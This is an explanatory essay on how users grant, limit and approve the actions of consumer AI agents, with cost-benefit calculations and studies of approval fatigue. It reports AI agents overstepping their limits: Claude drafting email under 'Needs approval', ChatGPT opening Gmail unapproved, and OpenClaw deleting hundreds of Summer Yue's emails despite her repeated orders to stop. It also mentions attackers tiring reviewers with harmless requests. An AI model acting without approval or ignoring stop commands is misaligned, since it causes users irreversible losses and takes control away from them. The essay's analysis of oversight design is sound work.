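Zhang and Xu make a fuller case for the user. They ask who should decide whether a customer allowed to compare prices, fill a basket and pay must do so by hand. They propose a "delegation right", which would let an account holder appoint an automated proxy and end the appointment at any time. The agent would act in her name and gain no power over the account that she lacks. The right wouldn't cover scraping, bypassing security checks or exposing other people's data.

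They argue against leaving the decision to the platform because it would discourage investment in agents. A user spends time teaching an agent how she shops, and the agent's maker spends money adapting it to one shop's site. The shop can then demand a share of the benefit by threatening to block the agent. Expecting this, the user and the maker invest less than they otherwise would, a problem economists call hold-up. An unconditional right for users to bring their agents would weaken the threat, but the maker would spend too little on safety because it doesn't bear the full cost when its agent overloads a site or leaks a third party's messages.

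Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation. A platform could exclude agents that failed standards on matters such as authorisation, security and record-keeping, but it couldn't turn away an agent that met them just for being automated. The balance would differ between services, because a shopping agent mostly handles its own user's affairs, while an agent in someone's WeChat account also reads what their friends have written.

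A mathematical model and simulations support this argument, but the simulations use illustrative values, so they show how it works without showing how much anyone would gain. The proposal also depends on testers being able to tell safe agents from unsafe ones. If they can't, certification adds paperwork to the unconditional right without screening out unsafe agents.

Services have better reason to object to shared passwords than to agents. If an agent identifies itself and uses a token with a narrow scope, the bank can tell what is acting and limit what it does, which addresses much of what the executives complained about to Mills. If a bank doesn't offer this kind of access, some customers will give an agent their password rather than do without one.

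### What current agents let users control

Once a service has given an agent access, the agent's own settings can narrow that access further. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) studied how well this works by reviewing 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users limit an agent, and by trying five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

They examine how users of each system specify a policy, how the software derives its internal rules from that policy, and how it enforces those rules. Of the 21 proposals, six accept ordinary sentences, five offer menus, three use security labels such as "public" and "private", two use structured rules and one lets users write code. (One system offers both sentences and menus, so it is counted twice.) The other five ask the user nothing and predict a policy from the request or the context.

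Nine systems can apply the user's choice exactly as given. Most of the others use a model to predict the rules or translate the user's words into rules, which adds a chance of misreading. Twelve systems can enforce the rules with ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. Several of the rest rely on a model to judge each action or write the checks.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems, looking for ones that demand little effort from the user, have a precise formal basis and enforce their rules predictably. None fully meets all three criteria, and none has a formal proof that its enforcement works. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The difficulty of changing permissions is probably the most serious gap for an agent that runs for weeks. All but one of the proposals also assume that the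 agent's maker is trustworthy.

To test the commercial agents, the researchers set up new accounts, gave the chatbots access to a dedicated Gmail account and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They tried the same tasks under each available setting, then withdrew permission and checked whether the agent still had access. They ran these tests in May and June 2026, before Muse or dots came out.

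| Agent | How the user set permissions | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Approved requests for access to a folder | Old sessions kept their access |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approved every action that a permission covered | Users couldn't approve anything in advance |
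| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode needed |
| Codex | Approved actions, or switched on an automatic reviewer | The reviewer covered every tool in the session or none |

An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that decides, in the user's place, whether an action may proceed. Codex users have to switch theirs on, while Claude seemed to have one that users couldn't see. With draft-writing set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt, an explanation that deserves the same caution as Muse's confession to Robb. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether.

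An unwanted draft does little harm, since nobody receives it. The misleading label matters more, because a user who picks "Needs approval" for several actions will assume it means the same thing for each. Gmail wouldn't block a mistaken send, because its compose scope allows both drafting and sending.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, didn't let users take back permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that permission, but older sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when the user reopened them. The only remedies Michael and Roesner found were the computer's own privacy controls, where those existed, and uninstalling the app.

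The researchers told Anthropic about the drafts on 2 July. They reported no fix for either fault in their paper, which cites news reports from as late as September. ChatGPT's chat mode has changed since the tests, and users can now approve actions in advance through OpenAI's four permission levels and "Always allow" button. A Claude user can repeat the draft test in a minute by choosing "Needs approval", asking for a draft and seeing whether a prompt appears.

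### Menus, written rules and predictions

Menus are the most common way to set permissions in commercial agents. They are quick and familiar, but users can choose only from the options the designer thought of. Robb, for example, wanted a third option when his menu offered only two.

Written rules can be much more specific than Gmail's scopes, which cannot limit access by date. Sharma and Grossman (2026) built *AC4A*, which lets a user grant access to the calendar for July, for example, by typing a sentence. A model turns the sentence into a formal permission, which the user can check and edit before it takes effect. If the agent later requests something the permission doesn't cover, a dashboard shows which permission is missing. But small permissions accumulate quickly and can overlap, so deleting one may leave the same data open through another, and AC4A relies on the user to notice. Michael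 and Roesner add that AC4A's enforcement depends on code from the connected services, so each service would have to take part.

Yan tested a simpler kind of rule in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Before supervising an agent through a simulated day, 35 of them chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The agent attempted 11 actions that the day's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who set rules blocked about 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% for those who approved every action one by one and 54% for those with an automatic reviewer. The difference between rules and the automatic reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent attempts the action.

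Ten of the 35 people chose "never" for access to private information, while only 6 of the 105 rules about spending, sending and deleting were "never". Of the 23 people who chose "ask" for private information, 15 let the agent read the bank transactions when asked, and 17 let it read private messages. The sample is small and nobody's real data was at stake, but the results are a reason to decide what an agent may read before it starts work, when people seem more willing to refuse.

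The third approach is to predict what the user would choose. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people what data they would let an assistant share in a range of invented situations. They built a model that learns from a person's earlier answers and from the answers of people with similar preferences. It predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy. With no earlier answers from a person, accuracy was 66.9%, and answers to one to four queries improved it by 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers accepted only high-confidence predictions, but this left some decisions unmade.

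An accuracy of 85.1% means the model gets about one decision in seven wrong. Wrongly sharing data is worse than wrongly withholding it, because shared data can't be taken back, while withholding only means an extra question for the user. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If these refer to decisions to share, as is most likely, then users would have withheld about 7% of the items the model shared. Combined with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that users wanted to share roughly 70% of the items and keep the other 30% private. The model would then have wrongly shared about 4.6% of all items, or around 15% of those users wanted to keep private.

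That is too much for medical records or bank details, though it might be acceptable for clothing sizes. Predictions could still help if the software used them only to suggest an answer or to refuse without asking. The participants' own choices weren't a perfect standard either, since Wu and colleagues found that they often gave an assistant too much access or too little.

Brigham and colleagues used a test system called Janus to compare six permission assistants, each involving the user in a different way, across three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. Input from the user could make the agent significantly safer and more private, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design was best in every situation, and the results also depended on how users behave, including whether they tire of answering prompts. One of the six assistants turns a single decision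 into a broader rule, and Yan notes that in the Janus tests a rule that suited one case could fail to fit a later one. Robb's approval of marketplace replies went wrong in much the same way.

Janus used simulated users, so it can't show what real people would tolerate. It is better evidence against a single design for everyone than for any particular design, but it is consistent with the other studies. A sensible arrangement would set firm limits on data the agent never needs, have the agent ask the user about unusual requests, and rely on predictions only where a wrong guess does little harm.

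### The smallest access for filing receipts

Suppose a self-employed designer wants an agent to save every emailed receipt and list the date, shop and amount in a spreadsheet. The obvious set-up is to connect her main mailbox and online storage. The table compares that access with the minimum the job requires.

| Part of the job | Obvious access | Smallest access |
|---|---|---|
| Finding receipts | Every message in the main mailbox | A separate mailbox that contains only receipts |
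| Marking a receipt as done | Gmail's modify scope, for labels | None, because the new row in the spreadsheet is enough |
| Saving copies | All her stored files | Files the agent creates itself |
| Recording amounts | All her spreadsheets | One spreadsheet |
| Sending mail, buying, logging in elsewhere | Whatever the connection happens to include | None |

A user can work around Gmail's coarse scopes by giving the agent a separate mailbox. She opens a new email account and connects the agent only to that one. In her old account, she sets a filter that forwards messages from the shops she uses and any message with "receipt" or "invoice" in the subject line. Google's software applies the filter, so the model can't widen it. Even if the connector requires full access to the new mailbox, the agent can read only the forwarded messages.

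Google's storage service does have a suitable scope, which covers only files a program has created or the user has opened with it. The agent can create the spreadsheet and the copies without seeing her contracts or tax returns. If a connector requests access to the whole drive instead, she can give the agent its own storage under the new account.

The filter should leave out messages that contain words like "password", "verify" or "code", and she shouldn't use the new address as the recovery address for any other account. Otherwise the agent would see the reset emails. Receipts show her home address and what she buys, so she may want to leave the pharmacy off the list.

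A filter is cruder than a language model and will miss a receipt headed "Thanks for your order!" from a shop she has never used before. Gmail's filters also forward only new mail, so she'll have to forward old receipts herself. She can forward any missed receipts by hand and compare the spreadsheet with her card statement every few months. A mistake would probably mean that she forgets to claim an expense.

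She also gives up some of the benefits of an always-on agent. If the agent can look up prices, it could still notice that the television on a receipt now costs $300 less, but it couldn't write to the shop from her usual address, so she would have to ask for the refund herself.

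## Choosing which actions need the user's approval

Limiting access isn't enough when a job needs a dangerous permission. The designer's receipt agent never has to send anything, but an agent that chases her unpaid invoices does, and the same permission lets it send a rude message to the wrong client. She can still require an approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop until she agrees to a particular action, but it is hard to decide which actions should have one.

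Mistral's agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. Under this blunt rule, the designer would have to approve every new row in her spreadsheet. OpenAI is more selective, and says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its *Operator System Card*, written for an earlier agent that worked in a web browser, also considered the potential harm to the user or others.

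### Four things to check

These criteria suggest checking whether the user can undo the action, who else will see it, how much a mistake could cost, and whether private data reaches anyone new.

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo: there must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Archiving a newsletter meets all three. Cancelling a phone contract fails the second, because the phone company must agree to restore the old price. Sending an email fails the third as soon as someone receives it, even if the sent copy is deleted.

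Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of how hard their effects are to undo. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 moved towards "harder to undo". A review by one person with AI help doesn't show which ratings were right, but it is a reason to choose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

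An action that other people see can change what they do, as when Usman took his family to Robb's building. To estimate the possible loss, the user should imagine a bad but believable outcome and count time and embarrassment as well as money. Sharing private data matters most when the recipient doesn't already have it. The agent's own reading of private data matters too, but the user has largely decided what it can read by choosing which accounts to connect.

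People who use agents at work make similar distinctions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners were fairly comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, and were strictest about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task.

A simple way to combine the checks is to let the agent act alone if the action passes all four, and to require approval if a mistake would be both permanent and visible to others, would cost more than the user could easily absorb, or would give private data to someone new. An action the user never asked for should also require approval, regardless of its other properties. The remaining cases need a closer look. The table applies these rules to ten everyday actions.

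| Action | Can the user undo it? | Who else sees it? | Loss from a bad mistake | Private data reaching someone new | Approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Almost none | None | No |
| Draft a reply | Yes | Nobody | Almost none | None | No |
| Archive a newsletter | Yes | Nobody | Under a dollar | None | No |
| Add a private calendar entry | Yes | Nobody | A missed appointment | None | No |
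| Invite people to an event | Only partly, since guests have seen it | The guests | Embarrassment, wasted time | The user's plans | Yes |
| Cancel a subscription | Sometimes, perhaps at a higher price | The company | Tens of dollars | Little | Usually |
| Permanently delete a file | No | Nobody | Potentially months of work | None | Yes |
| Share a folder by link | Only partly, since people may keep copies | Anyone with the link | Large | Everything in the folder | Yes |
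| Email a client or teacher | No | The recipient | Hundreds of dollars, or a relationship | Whatever the email contains | Yes |
| Send money to a person | Rarely | The recipient | The whole amount | Payment details | Yes |

The table leaves out purchases because they need spending limits as well as approvals. For comparison, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action for agents in banks. It rates contacting a customer or publishing something as "hard to reverse", but a trade within a cancellation window as "partially reversible". By this grading, an email to a customer is harder to undo than a trade that can still be cancelled.

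The same tool can appear in two rows. Adding a dentist's appointment with a calendar tool is harmless, but if the agent fills in the guest field, the tool sends invitations. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore checks the details of each request as well as the tool's name, classifies the request by the most serious effect it finds, and puts anything it doesn't recognise in the riskiest class. Changing the action can often avoid the need for an approval prompt. An agent that moves files to the bin leaves the user time to get them back, so it needs less supervision than one that deletes them permanently.

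An agent can send some messages without approval if their content is fixed. A seller could let an agent answer "yes, it's still available", since that reply can't reveal an address or accept an offer.

Sorting actions carefully doesn't always reduce the number of approval prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, mostly customer-service and office-style tasks, to compare how often different rules would have stopped the agent. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their software would have prompted the user 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times under a rule requiring approval for every change. Some of the software's prompts came from its additional protection against data leaks through web visits. Careful sorting should reduce prompts more in a home mailbox, where an agent may archive dozens of messages for every one it sends, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

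### The email that students wanted to check

The best evidence on where people want checkpoints comes from *Assistant or Actor?*, a small Virginia Tech study published in July 2026. Pochampally, An and Chen gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to complete with OpenClaw. All of them had used ChatGPT, and 12 had some experience of tools that act for the user, but none had used OpenClaw or anything similar. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and used invented documents and a test email account.

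After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures, including how well it had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings.

| Task | Stakes, as the researchers set them | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
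| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to approve the agent's actions significantly more for the email than for any other task. They wanted this least for the submission task, which had the highest stakes because a wrong answer could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with the submission. Their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed, how clear its plans were and how much they wanted to check its results didn't differ reliably between tasks.

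Pochampally and colleagues classed both the email and the submission as irreversible. But in the submission task, the agent only named a file and checked that nothing was missing, so the student could look at the file before handing it in. In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it first. The contrast is therefore mainly between advice and action, and is not evidence that people accept agents taking high-stakes actions alone.

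All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, and the researchers recorded that 18 also wanted a preview. Most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. It differs from annoyance at a bad result because a better-written email wouldn't prevent it. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

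One student had told OpenClaw to send an email to a professor once it was written, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions", because they might have wanted to add or leave out something. The student had agreed to send an email, but couldn't approve its wording before it was written. Users can approve the wording only if the agent checks with them between drafting the email and sending it.

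After the session, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. Eighteen thought OpenClaw was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, though 14 also thought it was more capable.

The study has serious limits. Twenty computer science students at one university don't represent the public well, and they knew that the documents were invented and that the email went to a test account. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email may have stood out partly because it was the agent's first drastic action. The email and submission tasks differed in reversibility, visibility, type of action and social awkwardness, so the study can't show which difference bothered the students. The email also had the lowest success rating, so disappointment with the writing may explain some of the lost trust. The students also reacted to a version of OpenClaw that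 sent email without a preview.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that less technical people with real accounts would probably want more control, which is plausible but untested. I'd rely on the narrower finding that people can be satisfied with an agent's work and still object to its finishing the job without them.

### Why the model shouldn't choose

An agent could decide for itself when to ask for approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models' judgement with pairs of short scenarios that differ mainly in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the bin in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

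The models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user's request no longer covered the action. Making an action irreversible reduced this rate by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made little difference, with changes ranging from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 2, although this feature may have driven the students' reaction to the email. These results come from only 12 pairs for each feature, and some of the pairs about stakes and reversibility changed other things as well.

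Every model also asked the user less often when it had to do the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when using tools. The two tests differed in several ways, so the reason for the drop is unclear. But when Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit rule about when to ask, they applied it correctly at least 97% of the time.

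"Always show me an email before you send it" is an easier instruction to follow than "use your judgement", even though newer models may judge better. Software outside the model can also enforce the email rule.

### The ask-or-act calculation

A fixed list doesn't settle the middle cases, such as whether the agent needs approval for each subscription it cancels, but a short calculation can help. The idea goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described an assistant called LookOut. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.) LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

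Horvitz compared the expected value of each option. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an action brings benefit B if the user wants it and does harm H if the user doesn't. Acting is then better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is above H / (B + H). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the software should be more than 90% sure before it acts. If the software can also ask the user, there are usually two thresholds. It does nothing when the probability is below the lower one, asks when it is between them and acts when it is above the higher one. LookOut's users could set both thresholds.

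At an approval checkpoint, the agent has already chosen an action, so the comparison is between acting now and asking first. The rule for clarifying a request, p × L > c, also weighs the chance of error and the loss against the cost of interrupting, but it assumes that the user's answer always removes the mistake. People sometimes approve bad actions, so the sum for an approval prompt needs r, the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked. Acting now has an expected loss of p × L. Asking first reduces this to p × (1 − r) × L but adds c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

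p × r × L > c.

*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) applies the same inequality to automatic reviewers, using it to decide when a second model should check the first one's work.

Suppose 2% of the agent's emails contain a mistake that would cost $200, the user catches 80% of such mistakes when asked for approval, and each interruption costs $0.30. Asking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.80 × $200 = $3.20 per email, more than ten times its cost. If wrongly archiving a newsletter costs $0.50, asking saves less than one cent at the same rates. At these rates, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $0.30 / (0.02 × 0.80) = $18.75, so the agent should ask before canceling a subscription that would cost $40 to restart, but not one that would cost $5.

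The 80% catch rate is probably generous, since people who decided on every action in Yan's simulated day managed 60%. Their rate varied a lot by action, with 79% stopping the agent from announcing publicly that they were travelling but only 12% stopping it from phoning the airport unasked. Mistakes inside a reasonable-looking action may be harder to spot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people reviewing an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The catch rate also tends to fall as the number of prompts grows.

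Asking the user to approve the email is still worthwhile if they catch far fewer mistakes than assumed, as long as they catch more than 7.5%. Asking about the newsletter would save only one cent even if they caught every mistake.

The cost of interrupting the user is also uncertain. Yan's participants took 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At $25 an hour, each answer costs less than six cents, but the participants had no other work to interrupt. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required. If each correct email is worth $5 to its sender, wrongly refusing 6% of them adds about 29 cents per email, nearly as much as the interruption.

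In principle, an agent could repeat this calculation before every question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates how much an answer would improve its decision and asks only if the gain exceeds the burden on the user. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, which included flight booking and shopping.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, were less successful with an adapted version. In simulated customer-service tasks, it completed slightly less of the work than agents that could ask freely, and took up slightly more of the user's attention. A cruder method, limiting the agent to between one and three questions per task, cut the demand on the user's attention by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. Confirmations that the service required, such as identity checks,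 didn't count towards the limit.

That exemption suggests a sensible arrangement for consumer agents. The maker or user does the calculation in advance for each kind of action and decides which kinds require approval. The agent can ask a small number of questions about everything else, but it must still get every required approval after it has used them up.

### What the calculation leaves out

If L includes only the user's losses, the calculation leaves out harm to other people. An agent protecting only Robb's interests would have ignored the evening that Usman's family wasted. The user may not know how large such losses are, and the people who bear them never agreed to the risk. The simplest correction is to add their losses to L at full value. An email that would cause a $5 loss to its sender through embarrassment and a $200 loss to its recipient is then treated the same as one that would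 cause the sender a $205 loss.

The formula also assumes that a correct action does no harm, but a user can feel delegation regret even when the email was good. If a user would pay $1 to avoid an email going out unseen, asking is worth more than $0.30 even if the agent never makes a mistake. Makers can't work out this figure from error rates, so they have to ask users or let them choose which actions need approval.

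Small losses add up under a standing permission. Suppose the agent archives 50 newsletters a day, with a 2% error rate and a cost of $0.50 per mistake. It would make 365 mistakes a year, costing $182.50. Approving each action would cost $5,475, so individual prompts still aren't worthwhile. But a weekly list that takes $1 worth of attention and catches 80% of the mistakes in time would cost $52 a year and prevent $146 in losses. The user should therefore judge a standing permission by its expected total loss, not by how trivial each action looks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so the agent's maker shouldn't infer a standing permission from a run of approvals.

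Averages are least useful for rare disasters. If an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $20,000 and the catch rate is 80%, asking saves only 16 cents on average, so under the formula the agent would go ahead without asking. But an agent that does this ten times a day has about a 3.6% chance of causing the loss within a year, and most households couldn't easily absorb a $20,000 loss. The 1 in 100,000 estimate is also likely to be a guess, since nobody has watched the agent long enough to check it. For losses the user couldn't afford, it is better to ignore p and require approval every time.

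## Making approval rules hold in practice

A rule that an agent must ask before it sends or deletes anything can fail in practice. If the user only typed the rule into a chat, the model can lose it. If the approval prompt does appear, the user may tap "Allow" without reading it, and the prompt then only delays the action.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. For several weeks she let an OpenClaw agent go through a small test inbox, and it suggested what to archive or delete without touching anything. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she again asked only for suggestions and added "don't action until I tell you to".

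The agent began deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows its plan to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped the agent by killing every process on the machine.

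Reports disagree about how much mail Yue lost. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, and Windows Central wrote "hundreds" of emails. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) says more than 200 but quotes no post by Yue to support that figure. The posts quoted in these reports contain no number. "Hundreds" is the safest description. The agent probably did not delete the whole inbox, because its plan spared recent messages and the keep list, and Yue interrupted it.

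Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of a job gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she said the summary dropped her instruction. A rule given at the start of a job is among the first things the software condenses. Çıtak reports that OpenClaw's own technical notes describe the problem and that other users had complained of losing days of context to it.

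When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something". The lost rule explains why nothing stopped the agent, but perhaps not fully why it started deleting when it had been asked for suggestions.

Her weeks of testing were good evidence that the model would follow the rule while the rule was still in its context. But the test inbox never filled that context, so the tests didn't show what would happen in a long session. A user who wants to test an approval rule should therefore try it on a job as large as the real one, using copies of old mail or an account where nothing important can be lost.

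Afterwards the agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory: show the plan, get approval, then act. A saved note is safer than a line in a chat because the software can reload it after each compaction. But the model still has to read and obey the note, just as it had to read and obey Yue's three orders to stop. Only killing the software worked, and that didn't require the model's cooperation.

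### Moving the rule out of the chat

Yue's agent didn't need permission to delete email for its task. An agent that only suggests what to archive can work with Gmail's read-only scope, and Google would have refused every deletion under that scope, regardless of what the summary had dropped. When a job does require a dangerous permission, the agent's software can hold each request until it finds a matching approval from the user. That rule is outside the model's context, so compaction can't remove it.

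Many rules have no such control behind them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public instruction files that programmers had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model sorted 4,661 candidate rules and marked 870 as concerning security, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4–16% of the security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. The extraction method found about two-thirds of the eligible rules in a sample of complete files, so these percentages apply only to the kind of rule it could find.

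A rule in one file forbade the agent to run a particular command, which a Claude Code setting can block. Another rule was "Never commit secrets or tokens". No built-in setting could enforce it, because the settings can match commands and file locations but can't detect whether a piece of text is a secret. The two rules look alike in the file, so the programmer can't see that the first is enforceable and the second is only a request to the agent. Yan also cites earlier evidence of how much can depend on a request: removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%.

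The percentages describe programmers' files and one product, so they shouldn't be applied to email. But a household can easily sort its own rules the same way.

| What the user writes | What could enforce it |
|---|---|
| "Never delete my mail" | A read-only token |
| "Ask before you send anything" | A prompt that the software requires for every send |
| "Don't write to my landlord" | A blocked address, if the agent's settings offer one |
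| "Don't promise anything I can't deliver" | Nothing, because the model has to judge each message |

A user who writes a rule like the last one can still get some protection by having the software enforce a broader rule. If the software requires the user's approval for every email, the user can check each one for rash promises. This protection doesn't depend on the model remembering the rule, but it does depend on the user paying attention to each email.

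### What programmers do with prompts

Discussions of approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing to requests without reading them, often cite a 93% approval rate from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes the figure to the company's own usage data and adds that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. By August the rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

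Many of these coding users can read the commands they approve, and they may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so their habits are a doubtful guide to those of someone whose agent sends five emails. A high approval rate also doesn't prove fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

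Testers who had seen few prompts were already missing 83% of the dangerous commands, and the decline after that looks like fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, which may explain some of the misses. Still, designers who only cut the number of prompts couldn't expect people like these to catch more than 17% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic found that experienced programmers let the agent proceed without prompts more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often while it works. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, that share is over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, and the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. So experienced programmers stop approving each step and instead watch for the agent going off course.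 Someone whose agent works overnight can't do that, and Anthropic doubts that the method will last, because it depends on users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when something goes wrong.

Many programmers also turn the prompts off for good. In Anthropic's August data, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

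### What other people do with them

There is less evidence about ordinary users. The best comes from Yan's simulated day, in which people who set their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. When their "ask" rules led to them being asked about an excess action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action and 46% for people with an automatic reviewer.

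Fatigue probably doesn't explain these results. The day lasted minutes and produced at most 18 prompts, and the people who saw all 18 were the strictest. The rule-writers' figure covers only actions they hadn't already blocked or allowed, so the three rates aren't strictly comparable. But the rule-writers had the highest approval rate for each of the seven excess actions. Before the day began, some rule-writers had said the agent should never do certain things that it later tried. Their rules sent 56 of those actions back to them as prompts, and they approved 24.

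People may approve a prompt because its request is specific and plausible, and refusing can feel like getting in the agent's way. This is a guess, because Yan didn't ask participants why they approved. Participants felt highly in control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least, so users' sense of control is a poor measure of how well a checkpoint protects them.

People benefit somewhat from watching an agent work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied manipulative website designs, such as terms hidden where few people scroll. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised an agent, largely because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the moving screen, and often missed the agent's actions.

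None of these studies followed ordinary people for weeks as they used their own accounts, so how quickly a household tires of prompts is unknown.

### The price of asking about everything

The earlier calculation for a single prompt also applies to a whole day. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions, of which five are emails and 95 are as harmless as archiving a newsletter. As before, 2% of actions are mistakes, a bad email costs $200, a wrongly archived newsletter costs $0.50 and each prompt costs $0.30.

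| Rule | Mistakes the user catches | Loss prevented | Cost of prompts | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the five emails | 80% | $16.00 | $1.50 | $14.50 gained |
| Ask about all 100, with attention intact | 80% | $16.76 | $30.00 | $13.24 lost |
| Ask about all 100, with attention worn down | 20% | $4.19 | $30.00 | $25.81 lost |

Asking about everything loses money even if the user stays alert, because the 95 extra prompts protect only $0.95 worth of newsletters. Fatigue also makes the user worse at reviewing the five emails that already came up for approval, so they prevent $4 of email losses a day instead of $16.

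The catch rates and the cost of a prompt are assumptions. If only the user's time counts, at about $0.06 a prompt, asking about the emails gains $15.70 and asking about everything at the lower catch rate loses $1.81, so the ranking stays the same. The catch rate matters more. Five email prompts would gain only $1.22 a day at the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic's testers managed, and would lose $0.50 at the testers' late-session rate of 5%.

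*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation of a coding agent, where asking for approval more often protected the user up to a point, then protected them less. The simulation used 125 actions and models standing in for people, so it can't establish where the turning point lies. The paper also raises the possibility that an attacker could deliberately tire a reviewer by generating harmless requests before the harmful one.

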